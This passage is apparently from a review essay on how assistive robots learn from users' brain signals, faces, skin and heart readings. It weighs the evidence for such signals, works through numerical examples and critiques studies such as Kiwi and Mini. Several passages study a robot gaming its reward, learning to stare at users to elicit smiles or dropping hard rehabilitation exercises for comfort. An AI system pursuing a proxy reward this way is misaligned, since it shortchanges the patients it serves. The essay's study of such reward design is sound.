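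The brain data came from public recordings from an earlier experiment, in which twelve people watched a robot that sometimes did something they did not expect. The researchers cut the recordings into two-second pieces and trained a neural network to distinguish responses to errors from responses to correct actions. They tested the network on each person after training it only on the other eleven, which is a strict test and avoids a long calibration session. Accuracy was 70% to 90% for most people, but little better than chance for some.

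The network, or decoder, gives each piece of recording one score for "error", a, and one for "no error", b. It converts them into a probability with the same rule that predicts which of several gestures a user will rank first:

p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the probability of an error, p, is 73%. The reward from the brain signal was 1 − p, or 0.27 here, and the program combined it with rewards for the task. An uncertain reading therefore has a smaller effect than a confident one. But p measures the decoder's confidence that an error occurred, not the severity of the error. A slight misjudgement that produces a clear brain response will reduce the robot's reward more than a serious one that produces a faint response.

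The researchers compared three rewards. The sparse reward counted only success and collisions. The hand-written dense reward also gave the arm points for staying close to an ideal path. The third added the brain signal to the task rewards. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 54% of attempts with the dense reward, 39% with the brain signal and none with the sparse reward. The paper calls the dense-reward and brain-signal results comparable. This may be right, because results varied so much between runs, but the gap is still large. The arm's route was also no more efficient with the brain signal than with the sparse reward.

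A dense reward is hard to beat because its writer already knows the right path. Nobody can write down the ideal sequence of encouragements for a stroke patient, so a signal nearly three quarters as successful as a perfect description would be very valuable to a coaching robot.

The experiment does not show that brain signals can do this, because nobody was watching the simulated arm. The twelve people had reacted to a different robot years before, so a program had to decide which recording to play after each movement, and the paper does not explain how. If it played error responses when the arm did something wrong, a rule written by the researchers identified the mistakes, and the brain data only made that rule less reliable. If it played the recordings in a fixed order, they contained no information about the arm's movements. The study is a reasonable test of how well a learning program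 copes with a decoder that makes mistakes, but it provides little evidence that a person could teach a robot this way.

Collecting the feedback live would also take 83 hours of watching, since the arm trained for 150,000 time steps and each would need a separate two-second piece. The Bremen arm needed only 60 to 90 actions because it had few options.

In November 2025, Kim, Shin and Jang, in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings to find out how much weight a robot should give to the brain signal. They changed the formula to

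R = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

so that a completely uncertain reading, with p at 0.5, adds nothing. With no brain signal, the simulated arm succeeded in 22% of attempts. The rate rose to 37% with α at 0.3 and fell to 14% with α at 0.5. The July paper had found the opposite pattern, with the best results at the highest weight it tried, 0.7. The two experiments differed in the formula and the length of training, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but a designer can't take a safe weight from either.

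At the highest weight in the November experiment, the arm also had the fewest collisions on average, though the numbers varied greatly. The researchers suggest that too much brain feedback made it overcautious. This makes sense because an arm that barely moves does little that people would see as an error. A coach trained this way might likewise learn to say almost nothing.

### How far this is from an assistive robot

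None of these arms was a socially assistive robot. The Bremen arm responded to gestures, and the Seoul arm moved a can in a simulation. In *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026) found 13 studies that used error potentials in this field. All 13 took place in laboratories, and their average accuracies ranged from 54% to 87%. In most of them, the researchers programmed the robot to make a mistake in 20% to 35% of trials.

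A good coaching robot should make far fewer mistakes, which would make its detector's alarms less trustworthy. If the robot gets 30 actions out of 100 wrong, a detector that correctly classifies 80% of errors and 80% of correct actions will raise 24 correct alarms and 14 false ones. If the robot gets only five wrong, the same detector will raise four correct alarms and 19 false ones, and the robot will mostly learn to avoid things it did well.

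Error responses may also be harder to detect in the people a coach works with. In one study the review describes, people showed weaker error responses when they did mental arithmetic while steering a robot. A patient concentrating on a difficult movement might too. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes a system for practising hand movements that used error potentials as feedback. Its detector was right 68.8% of the time for healthy participants and 64.2% for people with spinal cord injuries.

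The humanoid NAO has used error potentials in a game closer to social interaction. The robot chose one of three objects, and a person guessed which one from its gaze. Both adapted after wrong guesses, and correct guesses rose from 33% to between 70% and 90% within 10 to 40 rounds. Some of that gain came from people getting better at reading the robot.

Brain signals may be easier to use as a trigger than as a reward. *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction* describes a humanoid storyteller, built by Szafir and Mutlu, that estimated students' attention from slower brain rhythms. When attention dropped below a threshold, the robot spoke louder, nodded or made more eye contact. Students remembered the story significantly better with this robot than with one that did the same things at random moments. The comparison is strong because both groups had a lively storyteller,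 and remembering the story is a benefit whether or not the detector was right.

### Combining the two kinds of feedback

A robot can both ask users for feedback and observe them. In *Personalizing Activity Selection in Assistive Social Robots*, Maroto-Gómez, Malfaz and colleagues (2024) compared each method alone with a combination of the two. They used Mini, a desktop robot designed to entertain older adults and exercise their minds, although the participants were 24 university students. Each student had at least five 20-minute sessions with Mini over four weeks. Mini had to learn how much each student liked 15 activities, such as looking at animal photos or listening to Latin music.

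With one group, Mini asked for a rating from 0 to 5 after every activity. With another, it never asked and calculated the rating from the student's actions:

r = 2S + 2C + T

S is 1 if the student chose the activity and 0 if Mini did. C is 1 if the student did not cancel it, and T is 1 if it lasted about as long as it did for other people. All three are implicit feedback but not body signals. The formula is crude, since a video that Mini suggested could get at most 3 points even if the student loved it, while a dull one the student chose could get 5. With the third group, Mini also asked for a rating after about half of the activities, selected at random. When it asked, it averaged the student's answer with the calculated rating. Otherwise, it used the calculated rating alone.

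The researchers compared what Mini had learned with ratings that the students had given in a survey beforehand:

| | Always asked | Never asked | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, in points on the 0–5 scale | 1.36 | 1.66 | 0.77 |
| Correlation with the survey | 0.57 | 0.18 (not significant) | 0.81 |
| Activities per student | 89 | 104 | 143 |

Asking unsurprisingly beat the crude formula, but it is odd that the combination beat always asking, because the survey had asked students the same kind of question. A likely reason is that students in the combined group did 61% more activities than those whom Mini always asked, which gave Mini more chances to correct its estimates. Each estimate started at 5 and changed only when a student did the activity. One student in the always-asked group never played "noise", so Mini's estimate stayed at 5, although the student had given it a 2 in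 the survey. Being asked fewer questions can't explain the extra activities, because the group that was asked none did far fewer than the combined group. With eight students per group, a few keen ones could have accounted for the extra activities.

Maroto-Gómez and colleagues also found no significant difference between the groups in how long students interacted with Mini, and suggest that people do not mind constant questions. With eight students per group, the study is too small to establish that, but it does suggest that a robot can ask half as often without learning less.

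Mini chose at random when to ask, but a robot could ask only when it is unsure. Maroto-Gómez and colleagues mention an object-fetching robot by Whitney and colleagues that asked only when necessary. This made the interaction more fluent, but the robot did not learn from one interaction to the next.

A made-up example shows how much a robot that reads body signals could gain by asking questions when a reading is ambiguous. Suppose that 70 of 100 readings are clear and the detector interprets 90% of them correctly, while the other 30 are ambiguous and it interprets 60% of them correctly. Without questions, the robot gets 81 of the 100 rewards right. If it asks 30 questions at random moments and 95% of the answers are right, it gets about 85 right. If it asks those questions after the ambiguous readings instead, it gets between 91 and 92 right.

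A brain signal can also prompt a deliberate correction. In another study covered by the 2026 review, a robot picked targets for a drill while a person supervised it. If the detector found an error potential, the robot began a correction sequence, and the person pointed it to the right target with a hand gesture that sensors read from the arm muscles. The drill reached 97.3% of the correct targets. In a test with two people, the brain detector was right only 54% of the time, so the drill's accuracy was probably due mostly to the gestures.

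All these designs have trouble with readings that are clear but wrong. When Robovie's participant 3 stared at the robot's fast-moving arms, the signal was clear, so a robot that asked only when in doubt would not have asked and would have kept speeding up. Such a robot therefore needs to check some of its confident readings too. In the example above, asking after one in twenty clear readings would add three or four questions to the 30, and the robot would learn from the answers over time whether this person stares out of interest or alarm.

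## How accurate the signals are and what they measure

The Robovie visitor who stared gave a clear signal, but the reward formula scored it as the opposite of what it meant. Errors can also occur earlier, when a sensor misses the important movement or a program learns from labels that don't match what people feel. Some of these errors only slow a robot's learning, while others cause it to learn the wrong thing.

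### What the sensors miss

Gunes and Churamani describe a sensor-placement mistake in a study Gunes worked on. Thirty people played a memory game on a desktop computer and in virtual reality, wearing a heart-rate sensor on the chest and a muscle sensor on the forearm they played with. When the game got hard, players visibly tensed the other hand in their lap, which had no sensor. The researchers noticed this only after the study. The various learning methods they tried on their data gave unpromising results for both valence and arousal. Gunes and Churamani advise researchers to study how people show their feelings during a task before deciding where to put the sensors.

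Emotional sweating is strongest on the palms and fingers, but a device worn like a watch, though convenient, measures skin conductance at the wrist. Küster and Kappas point out that official guidelines do not recommend this site because sweating there may have more to do with body temperature than with emotion. The man at the magazine shelf is exercising, so a program using data from a wristband might report that he is upset when he is only warm.

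Many consumer watches also show a "stress score", typically calculated from heart rate and the variation between beats. Exercise, coffee and laughter can affect these measurements too, so a watch could count every heartbeat correctly and still give a misleading score. To test the score, researchers would have to ask wearers many times a day how stressed they feel and check whether it rises and falls with their answers. Comparing the watch's pulse readings with those from a chest electrode would only show whether it measures pulse accurately.

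The robot itself can affect the readings. Sudden noises can raise skin conductance, and Küster and Kappas list loud robot motors as a possible cause. Meeting a new robot may also change skin conductance about as much as stress or fear does. Küster and Kappas recommend giving people time to get used to the equipment and the robot. In one study with iCat, for example, researchers attached the sensors to the children 15 minutes before the experiment.

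Cameras lose faces when users bend over a tablet or turn to a shelf, and poor lighting, deep wrinkles and differently shaped eyebrows make faces harder to analyse. *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviews how well software detects individual facial movements, such as a lowered brow. The software agreed with trained human coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit pictures taken from the front, but accuracy fell below 83% in a 2017 contest with everyday images.

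The contest also used a score called F1, which combines the share of real movements a program finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The programs scored below 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 is more informative than accuracy here because most movements are absent from most pictures, so a program can achieve high accuracy by rarely reporting any. Newer software should do better, but even perfect detection of a lowered brow would not show whether the person is angry, puzzled or short-sighted.

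### What an accuracy figure means

Barrett et al. stress that researchers in this field use "accuracy" to mean agreement between people's judgements, because no instrument can independently establish what someone feels. The choice of material can make a detector look better than it is. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* explains that researchers usually start with a list of emotions and then choose films, music or stories that separate them as clearly as possible. A detector that distinguishes the most frightening clip from the saddest one may still fail to recognise mild annoyance during an exercise.

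The basketball study's models reproduced a therapist's judgements. The best source of labels depends on what the robot has to learn. The man's own labels are the right ones for learning whether the robot is standing too close to him, but the therapist's may be better for learning whether he is too tired to exercise safely.

Even with perfect labels, an accuracy figure can mislead if the state is rare. Suppose a user is frustrated 10% of the time, and a detector raises an alarm in 80% of the frustrated moments (its sensitivity) and no alarm in 80% of the others (its specificity). In 100 moments, it raises 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so only about 31% of its alarms are right. When it raises no alarm, however, it is right 97% of the time, so it is much more useful for confirming that the robot can carry on than for deciding when the robot should step in.

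This detector is 80% accurate, whereas a program that never reported frustration would be 90% accurate but useless. A stricter detector might recognise only 60% of the frustrated moments but correctly ignore 95% of the others. About 57% of its alarms would be right. Which detector is better depends on whether a needless offer of help bothers the user more than a missed one.

The calculation is different for a robot that averages many readings instead of acting on each one. In the basketball study, the program's judgements of liking matched the therapist's 81.1% of the time. Suppose that a program with accuracy a makes random errors, equally often in both directions. If a player likes a behaviour in a share p of trials, the program will report liking in a share

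q = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1) × p

The term (1 − a) is the same for every behaviour, so it cancels out when the robot compares two of them. The measured difference is the real difference multiplied by 2a − 1, which is 0.62 for an accuracy of 81.1%. If the player likes one movement of the hoop in 70% of trials and another in 50%, the program will report about 62% and 50%, so a real difference of 20 percentage points appears as about 12.

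The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected. Here, 1 / 0.62² is about 2.6, so a robot that would need 100 trials with perfect labels needs about 260. The extra trials are a real burden for the player, but the robot will still tend towards the right movement.

### Errors that do not average out

That reassuring result depends on errors being equally common after every behaviour. Suppose a coaching robot can give quiet encouragement, which its user likes 70% of the time, or tell a joke, which he likes 60% of the time. When he likes either behaviour, the robot's detector recognises this 80% of the time. But it also mistakenly reports liking 20% of the time when he dislikes the encouragement and 50% of the time when he dislikes a joke, because he smiles politely at jokes.

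| | Quiet encouragement | Joke |
|---|---|---|
| User really likes it | 70% | 60% |
| Correct reports of liking | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% |
| Mistaken reports of liking | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% |
| Total reports of liking | 62% | 68% |

The robot will mistakenly learn to prefer jokes, and more trials will strengthen the error. If it uses both behaviours equally often, the detector's overall accuracy is 74%, which does not reveal the problem. Designers could find it by calculating accuracy separately for each behaviour.

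Errors like this are likely because a robot's behaviour often affects the signal directly. Answering the robot's question moves the user's mouth and changes their breathing. Faster gestures may make the robot's motors louder. When the robot turns to face the user, the user may smile only because people smile at an audience.

The evidence for this last effect is fairly good. Barrett et al. describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, in which only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winners smiled with wrinkles around the eyes. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighter's reported happiness did. Küster and Kappas cite an experiment by Fridlund in which people smiled more at funny videos if they believed a friend was watching the same videos elsewhere. A robot that uses smiles as its reward could therefore learn to keep looking at its user, whether or not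 the user enjoys it.

### Whether faces reveal emotions

Researchers disagree about how closely emotions correspond to bodily signs. According to basic emotion theory, which van Heijst et al. (2023) review, a few emotions each have their own physiology and function, and most versions of the theory also give each one a characteristic expression. Its supporters agree that these emotions include at least happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. Supporters of the rival theory of constructed emotion think the brain forms each emotion from bodily sensations, past experience and the situation. If so, anger may look and feel quite different from one person to another, or in the same person from one day to the next.

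Barrett et al. support the second view. They cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, which tested whether people make the expected face when something provokes an emotion. The expected face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The intensity of the expression correlated with the measure of emotion at 0.31 on average. A later version, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), reports an average co-occurrence of 13% for complete expressions and 23% when partial ones are included, with a correlation of 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

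A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It argues that the association is up to one and a half times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of social and personality psychology. It also criticises the original paper for excluding studies that compared the same person at different moments, and for leaving studies of amusement out of the main analysis of happiness. It argues that including them would have made the association larger still.

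The two sides are partly answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 may be large for psychology, but it is small for judging one person's feelings from their face. If feelings and expressions both follow a bell curve, a program that uses the expression to guess whether a feeling is stronger or weaker than average will be right about 60% of the time. By the earlier formula, that accuracy shrinks the measured differences between behaviours to a fifth of their true size, so telling the behaviours apart takes about 25 times as many trials.

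The reply's objection about comparisons within the same person matters for robots because a learning robot only needs to determine whether Alice looks happier after one behaviour than after another, not whether she is happier than Bob. People differ in how expressive they are, so studies that compare different people can hide a closer link between feeling and expression within each person.

How reliably a facial expression indicates an emotion also depends on the emotion. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (2013), a review of laboratory experiments, found a close link between amusement and smiling in several studies, but only a weak to moderate link between smiling and other positive emotions. Surprise and disgust produced the expressions traditionally associated with them in only a minority of cases. Smiles are therefore a better reward signal for a robot that tells jokes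 than for one that has to detect whether its user is content.

Most studies also leave out how often an expression appears without the emotion. Barrett et al. found this gap so often that they could not judge how specific most expressions are. For a robot, that rate matters as much as how often the emotion produces the expression, because the robot has to infer the feeling from the face. If a man lowers his brow in 30% of frustrated moments and 10% of others, and is frustrated 10% of the time, only a quarter of his lowered brows indicate frustration.

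### Whether the heart and skin do better

Siegel et al. (2018) combined 204 studies with 8,443 participants, in which experimenters provoked an emotion and recorded changes in the heart, skin or breathing. The table gives the average change from rest in standard deviations, for heart rate and for brief skin conductance responses:

| Provoked state | Heart rate | Skin conductance responses |
|---|---|---|
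| Anger | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Disgust | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Neutral | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Skin conductance responses increased by similar amounts in all five emotions and by much less in the neutral condition, as expected of a measure of arousal. Heart rate differed more between the emotions on average, but varied widely from study to study, particularly for anger and fear.

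Siegel et al. tested whether the emotions differ in their overall pattern, even if no single measure separates them, by training a support vector machine on all the measures together. It chose between the five emotions and the neutral state, and was right in 76 of 241 cases (31.5%). Random guessing among six equally common states would be right 17% of the time, but 75 of the 241 cases were anger, so always answering "anger" would have been right in only one fewer case.

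This is strong evidence against a universal bodily pattern for each emotion that a robot could look up, but weaker evidence about what a robot could learn from one person. Each case was an average from a whole study, so it would not show that one person's hands reliably sweat in anger and heart reliably races in fear. The researchers also had to estimate more than half of the values because most studies had recorded only a few measures.

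Bucci, Marino and Beschastnikh (2023), in *Affective Robots Need Therapy*, conclude that roboticists should stop trying to classify feelings from such signals. They argue that it would make more sense to build a tail-wagging detector than a dog happiness detector, because dogs can't report whether they are happy. Similarly, a program may be able to recognise a smile, but identifying the feeling behind it requires interpretation.

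The main example is a researcher who tries to measure trust through skin conductance. Trust combines several feelings, thoughts and actions, so it is not one state that a sensor could measure. Asking participants also has problems, because few people have practice in observing their feelings, and participants may mean something different by "trust" than the researcher does. Trust also depends on a person's history with others, which the recording does not show.

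Detectors describe more accurately what they measure when they report only visible behaviour, such as "smile" rather than "happiness". But a robot rewarded for smiles will try to elicit them whichever label the detector uses.

Gunes and Churamani consider the six classic emotions mostly irrelevant to real interactions with robots. A coaching robot rarely has to distinguish fear from disgust. They suggest having people rate valence, arousal and their sense of control on picture scales, or use a wheel with 20 families of emotions that they can combine.

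### Finding the cause

Correctly identifying the user's state does not reveal its cause. In *Context2*, Candon and Vázquez give the example of a robot helping someone prepare a meal. A smile just after the robot hands over a spoon may show approval, but the same smile may mean that the person feels awkward if the robot has only been watching.

The delay between an event and the body's response makes the cause harder to identify. Error potentials appear quickly, but a skin conductance response usually starts one to three seconds after the event and takes longer to peak. By then, the robot may have started another action, and its program will attribute the response to the wrong one.

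Some programs that learn from people's feedback deal with this by dividing it among several recent actions. They need a model of how long people take to respond, and a common choice is the gamma distribution. Its curve starts at zero, since nobody responds instantly, climbs to a peak and then falls slowly. A simple version is

f(t) = (t / θ²) × e^(−t/θ)

where t is the delay and θ is the most likely delay. The average delay is 2θ. Each action receives the share of the area under the curve that corresponds to the time when the robot was performing it.

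Suppose a robot starts a new action every two seconds. It nods, then waves, then speaks, and the user frowns one second after it has started speaking. A program that ignores the delay blames the speech for everything. The gamma model divides the blame as follows:

| | θ = 1 second | θ = 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking (started 1 second ago) | 26% | 9% |
| Waving (1 to 3 seconds ago) | 54% | 35% |
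| Nodding (3 to 5 seconds ago) | 16% | 27% |
| Anything earlier | 4% | 29% |

With the shorter delay, the model assigns most of the blame to the wave. With the longer one, which might suit a slower signal such as skin conductance, no action gets as much as half. The model corrects the timing on average but can't identify the cause of this particular frown, so the robot needs many more examples to tell the actions' effects apart. The model also needs a θ that suits the signal and the person.

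Akalin and Loutfi's main reservation about implicit reward is that slow social signals can lengthen learning, and the last column of the table shows one reason why. A robot can reduce the problem by acting less often. Robovie's behaviours lasted about ten seconds each, so most quick reactions would have occurred during the behaviour that caused them. But the man at the shelf may not want a coach that pauses for ten seconds after each action.

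### Whose signals detectors misread

Context can also change what an expression means. Gunes and Churamani describe a project to support the wellbeing of workers over 45. Researchers recorded people at four sites in Germany, Italy and the UK as they did a memory task, took part in a video conference and played an operation game. Programs trained on public collections of faces gave labels such as "surprise" and negative valence to people who were concentrating. Programs trained on the work recordings could infer people's emotional state, although the task and setting still affected how well the programs performed. A coach with an ordinary face detector might therefore try to cheer the man up whenever he was working hard.

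Age is another source of error. Public collections mostly contain young and middle-aged adults, and programs trained on them tend to be less accurate for children and older people, two of the main groups that socially assistive robots are meant to help. The evidence on bodily responses has a similar gap. Siegel et al. excluded studies of children, clinical groups and older adults, the last because age-related changes in the autonomic nervous system would have made the results hard to interpret.

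Students may not represent other adults well. In the fear studies that Siegel et al. analysed, heart rate barely changed in student samples but rose clearly in samples from the wider community. The experiments may have frightened the students less, or their bodies may have responded less to the same fear. Either way, a detector tuned to students could perform differently with a robot's actual users.

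Evidence on culture is mixed. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Bownds, 2020) describes a study in which Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. About 70% of the links between 16 expressions and the situations in which they occurred were the same across world regions. That is considerable agreement, but the study did not measure what the people in the videos felt.

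Barrett et al. give examples of facial movements whose meaning differs between cultures. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and Maori in New Zealand interpreted a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat or anger, although Western researchers usually call it fear. Raising the eyebrows quickly is a friendly greeting in some places, can mean "yes" in Samoa, and is an impolite way for adults to greet each other in Japan. A robot that uses this movement as feedback would need different rules in different countries.

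Disability and medication can change a signal without changing the feeling behind it. A stroke can weaken one side of the face, so a stroke survivor may smile with only half their mouth. Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, which can make an interested person look bored. Beta blockers, common drugs for heart disease and high blood pressure, limit the rise in heart rate during stress. Drugs that block the chemical messenger acetylcholine, including some for an overactive bladder, can reduce sweating. Many people who use a coaching robot will have at least one such condition or prescription.

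Some people's signals also go in the opposite direction from the average. Barrett et al. note that skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same during anger. If a signal has its usual meaning for 80% of users and the reverse for 20%, a general detector may appear 80% accurate but be wrong nearly all the time about one user in five. Longer training would make the robot worse for those users, as for the staring visitor, and would have no effect for people who show no response, like the three whom Robovie's researchers excluded.

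### Why a poor signal can still help

Many of these differences matter less if the robot has a separate model for each person, as in the basketball study. Such a model could learn that a particular man smiles with only one side of his mouth, or that he laughs when he is annoyed. Much of the evidence against universal expressions therefore doesn't rule out using an individual's expressions as feedback. However, the model would need new training data if the person's medication changed, and the people whose signals are hardest to interpret may also find it hardest to label the data.

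Combining several signals also improves accuracy. If three detectors are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated errors, a robot that follows the majority will be right about 78% of the time. The gain is smaller if the errors have a common cause, such as when the man reaches for the top shelf and the effort raises his pulse, makes him sweat and twists his face.

Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, who defend basic emotion theory, now also accept in *Debate* that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they point to the voice, gaze, touch and movements of the head and body. Küster and Kappas suggest that if a user becomes more aroused while looking at the robot and smiling at it, the interaction is probably going well. Each of these signs is ambiguous on its own, but the combination has fewer possible explanations.

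Candon and Vázquez tested a combination of signals and context with 194 people who played Space Invaders online. A computer-controlled partner helped them shoot enemies, either before it had finished its own share or only afterwards. The researchers then used programs to predict which kind of partner each player preferred, if either. All the programs used the players' answers to a survey, and the researchers tried adding every combination of reactions recorded by webcam, personal details and the game log.

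All four learning methods did best with a combination that included the reactions and at least one of the other two kinds of information. Only three of the eight possible combinations fit this description, so the result is encouraging, although the four methods used data from the same players and were likely to agree. Two of the methods did worse with all the information than with only part of it, so more sensors can make predictions worse, especially when there are few examples to learn from.

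The best argument for using noisy signals is that a robot can improve its behaviour without identifying feelings. It only needs a signal that favours the better behaviour slightly more often than the worse one. Suppose again that a user likes one behaviour 70% of the time and another 50% of the time, and that the robot tries each 20 times and picks the one with the better score. With perfect labels, it will choose correctly about 91% of the time. If errors are random, it will choose correctly about 79% of the time with 81.1% accuracy and about 60% of the time with 60% accuracy. All three are better than choosing at random, and a wrong choice between two fairly popular behaviours does little harm.

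This argument is sound for random errors, and critics of emotion recognition sometimes overlook it. It fails if the errors favour one of the behaviours, as with the polite smiles at jokes. A detector that is 65% accurate after every behaviour could therefore be a safer source of reward than one that averages 80% but far too often classes reactions to jokes as positive. A personal model can help with polite smiles only if its labels come from someone who can tell when the user is being polite.

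### What vision-language models add

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can use much more context than older face software, which often worked with a cropped image of the face. A robot can give a model the whole scene, the recent conversation and the robot's recorded errors, so the model can connect a laugh with the ball the robot has just dropped, or a furrowed brow with a difficult exercise. This context makes some of the mistakes that Gunes and Churamani describe easier to avoid.

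Using context better does not show for certain what the person feels. A model that agreed with every observer would still be wrong about a man who hides his pain well. It also can't account for his beta blocker or a bad night's sleep unless someone has told the robot about them.

As with iCat's mood detector, the model may rely on the situation and ignore the person. If its input includes three failed attempts to reach a shelf, "frustrated" is a sensible answer whatever the man's face looks like. Researchers could test for this by hiding the face in the images and checking whether the answers change. If they barely change, the model is predicting how people usually feel in such a situation. A robot could use that prediction to decide when to offer help, but using it as a reward would teach the robot to create situations that most people enjoy, even if this man does not.

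## When comfort is not the goal: benefit, manipulation and consent

Even if a robot read its user's comfort without error, never mistaking effort for distress or a polite smile for a real one, it could still be a poor coach for the man at the magazine shelf. Regaining the use of an arm takes many tiring and sometimes frustrating repetitions, and he would be more comfortable without them.

### A coach that drops the hard exercise

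Suppose the robot can suggest a lower or a higher shelf, and its reward is the man's comfort on a scale from 0 to 1. His comfort averages 0.8 at the lower shelf and 0.5 at the higher one, but each repetition gives his arm one unit of recovery at the lower shelf and three at the higher one. At first the robot divides the 20 repetitions in a session equally between the shelves, so he gains 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 = 40 units per session, and his average comfort is 0.65.

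The robot soon learns that the lower shelf brings more reward, and a better sensor would only have made it learn this sooner. It now suggests the higher shelf only when it picks at random. If it does that 10% of the time, it suggests the higher shelf about once per session. The man's average comfort rises to 0.79, and his recovery falls to 19 + 3 = 22 units.

The higher shelf might become comfortable with practice, say after 100 repetitions. He would complete those in ten sessions if the robot used both shelves equally, but he needs 100 sessions with the robot that seeks comfort. A robot that takes later rewards into account could in principle avoid this mistake. But ten sessions are 200 repetitions across both shelves, and a reward 200 steps away counts for only 13% of its value with γ at 0.99, and for practically nothing with γ at 0.9. The robot would also have to continue an uncomfortable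 exercise long enough to discover that it becomes comfortable. The reward also doesn't include whether the man can reach his own kitchen cupboard next year.

Comfort does matter for recovery, because a patient who hates the sessions may give up. According to research that Matarić and colleagues cite, patients fail to keep up rehabilitation exercises mainly because they lack motivation. In the team's own trial, patients preferred the more enthusiastic versions of the robot, and some kept exercising after the experiment ended. A robot could therefore treat comfort as a limit, choosing the most useful exercise that keeps discomfort below a level the man and his therapist have agreed on. It would gain nothing by making a tolerable exercise easier.

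Tapus and Mataric hoped that the skin sensors they planned for their stroke coach would improve patients' performance. They referred to the Yerkes-Dodson law of 1908, which says that people generally perform best at a moderate level of arousal. A robot that followed this law would try to rouse a listless patient as well as calm a tense one. But the best level differs between people and tasks, so the robot would still have to measure performance to find it.

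### Rewarding completed exercises

*User—robot personality matching and assistive robot behavior adaptation for post-stroke rehabilitation therapy* (Tapus, Ţăpuş and Matarić, 2008) used participants' performance as the reward. Twelve healthy adults moved pencils from one bin to another for 15 minutes while a wheeled robot encouraged them. They used their non-dominant arm to make the task a little more like a stroke patient's.

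The robot could adjust its distance, speed and style of encouragement. For extroverts, the styles ranged from coach-like shouts of "Move! Move!" to milder encouragement. For introverts, they ranged from supportive to nurturing, with remarks such as "I'm here for you."

Every second, the program counted the exercises completed in the previous 15 seconds, and it averaged these counts over a minute. The robot kept its settings as long as the average was at least seven. Otherwise, it tried variations using a method much like Robovie's. After ten minutes, the threshold dropped to six to allow for tiredness.

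The participants then told the researchers which settings they preferred. With 11 of the 12, the robot had mostly used the preferred style. With the twelfth, it had started at the opposite end of the range and reached that style only towards the end. It missed the preferred distance for three participants, all of whom had worked about equally fast at both distances. It did worse at matching the preferred speed, and many participants had not clearly noticed that the speed varied.

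These misses show that, with such a reward, the robot can learn a preference only if it affects the number of exercises. If the man dislikes having the robot close but does just as many exercises anyway, the reward does not teach the robot to back away.

People may have come to prefer the style they had heard most, which makes the matches less convincing. Tapus and colleagues also didn't compare their adaptive robot with one whose settings stayed the same, so their results don't show that the adaptation made people exercise more.

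An earlier experiment with 19 people is some evidence that style matters. Introverts spent an average of 7.4 minutes with a gentle robot and 6.1 with a challenging one, while extroverts spent 5.2 minutes with the gentle robot and 8.1 with the challenging one. However, the speech recogniser sometimes mistook breathing or background noise for "stop" and ended the session early, so the times don't always reflect when people wanted to stop.

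The robot also had little time to learn. In another experiment, it had four voices instead of four styles, which made 36 combinations with the three distances and three speeds. It tried five combinations per round for a minute each, so a 15-minute session allowed three rounds at most. The researchers expected the robot to have many sessions to learn in real therapy.

Counting exercises also has flaws. A careful reach counts the same as a jerky one in which the patient uses the trunk to make up for the arm, and the patient who raised an empty hand got credit without doing the exercise. If the robot could also choose the exercise, it would favour whichever one the man can repeat fastest, which is probably the lower shelf again. And if shouting makes an exhausted patient move two more pencils a minute, the robot will keep shouting, because the count doesn't measure pain.

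### Rewarding difficulty

In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism*, Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) made difficulty part of the reward. They put a small tabletop robot called Kiwi into the homes of 17 autistic children aged 3 to 7, for an average of 41 days. Kiwi played a space explorer who needed help getting home, and the child helped by playing mathematics games on a tablet, such as putting five moon rocks into a box.

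There were ten types of game, each with five levels of challenge. If the child made no more than five mistakes, the robot's reward was the level, so a game at level 4 earned 4 points. If the child made more, the robot lost the same number of points. When a child stays within the limit in a share s of games at level c, the average reward is

c × s − c × (1 − s) = c × (2s − 1)

For an imaginary child, the calculation might look like this:

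| Level | Games within the mistake limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 90% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 70% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 0 |

The robot would settle on level 3, where the child usually succeeds but has to work for it. A second reward, for hints, favoured the least help that kept the child within the mistake limit, so it rewarded Kiwi for letting children work things out for themselves.

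The robot can't earn this reward with easy games, but the reward ignores how the child feels. The robot earns as much when a child finishes a game in tears after five mistakes as when a child makes none. The formula can also favour a level at which the child often fails. If a child always succeeds at level 3 and succeeds in 81% of games at level 5, the robot earns an average of 3.0 points per game at level 3 and 3.1 at level 5. Some children would enjoy the harder level, but others would refuse to play.

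The robot's choice of level began to settle only after more than 100 games, or about ten sessions at the average of 13 games per session. Children completed only 14 sessions on average, so many of them spent most of the study with a robot that was still learning which level to choose. Its choice of hints settled faster, after 25 to 50 mistakes and requests for help.

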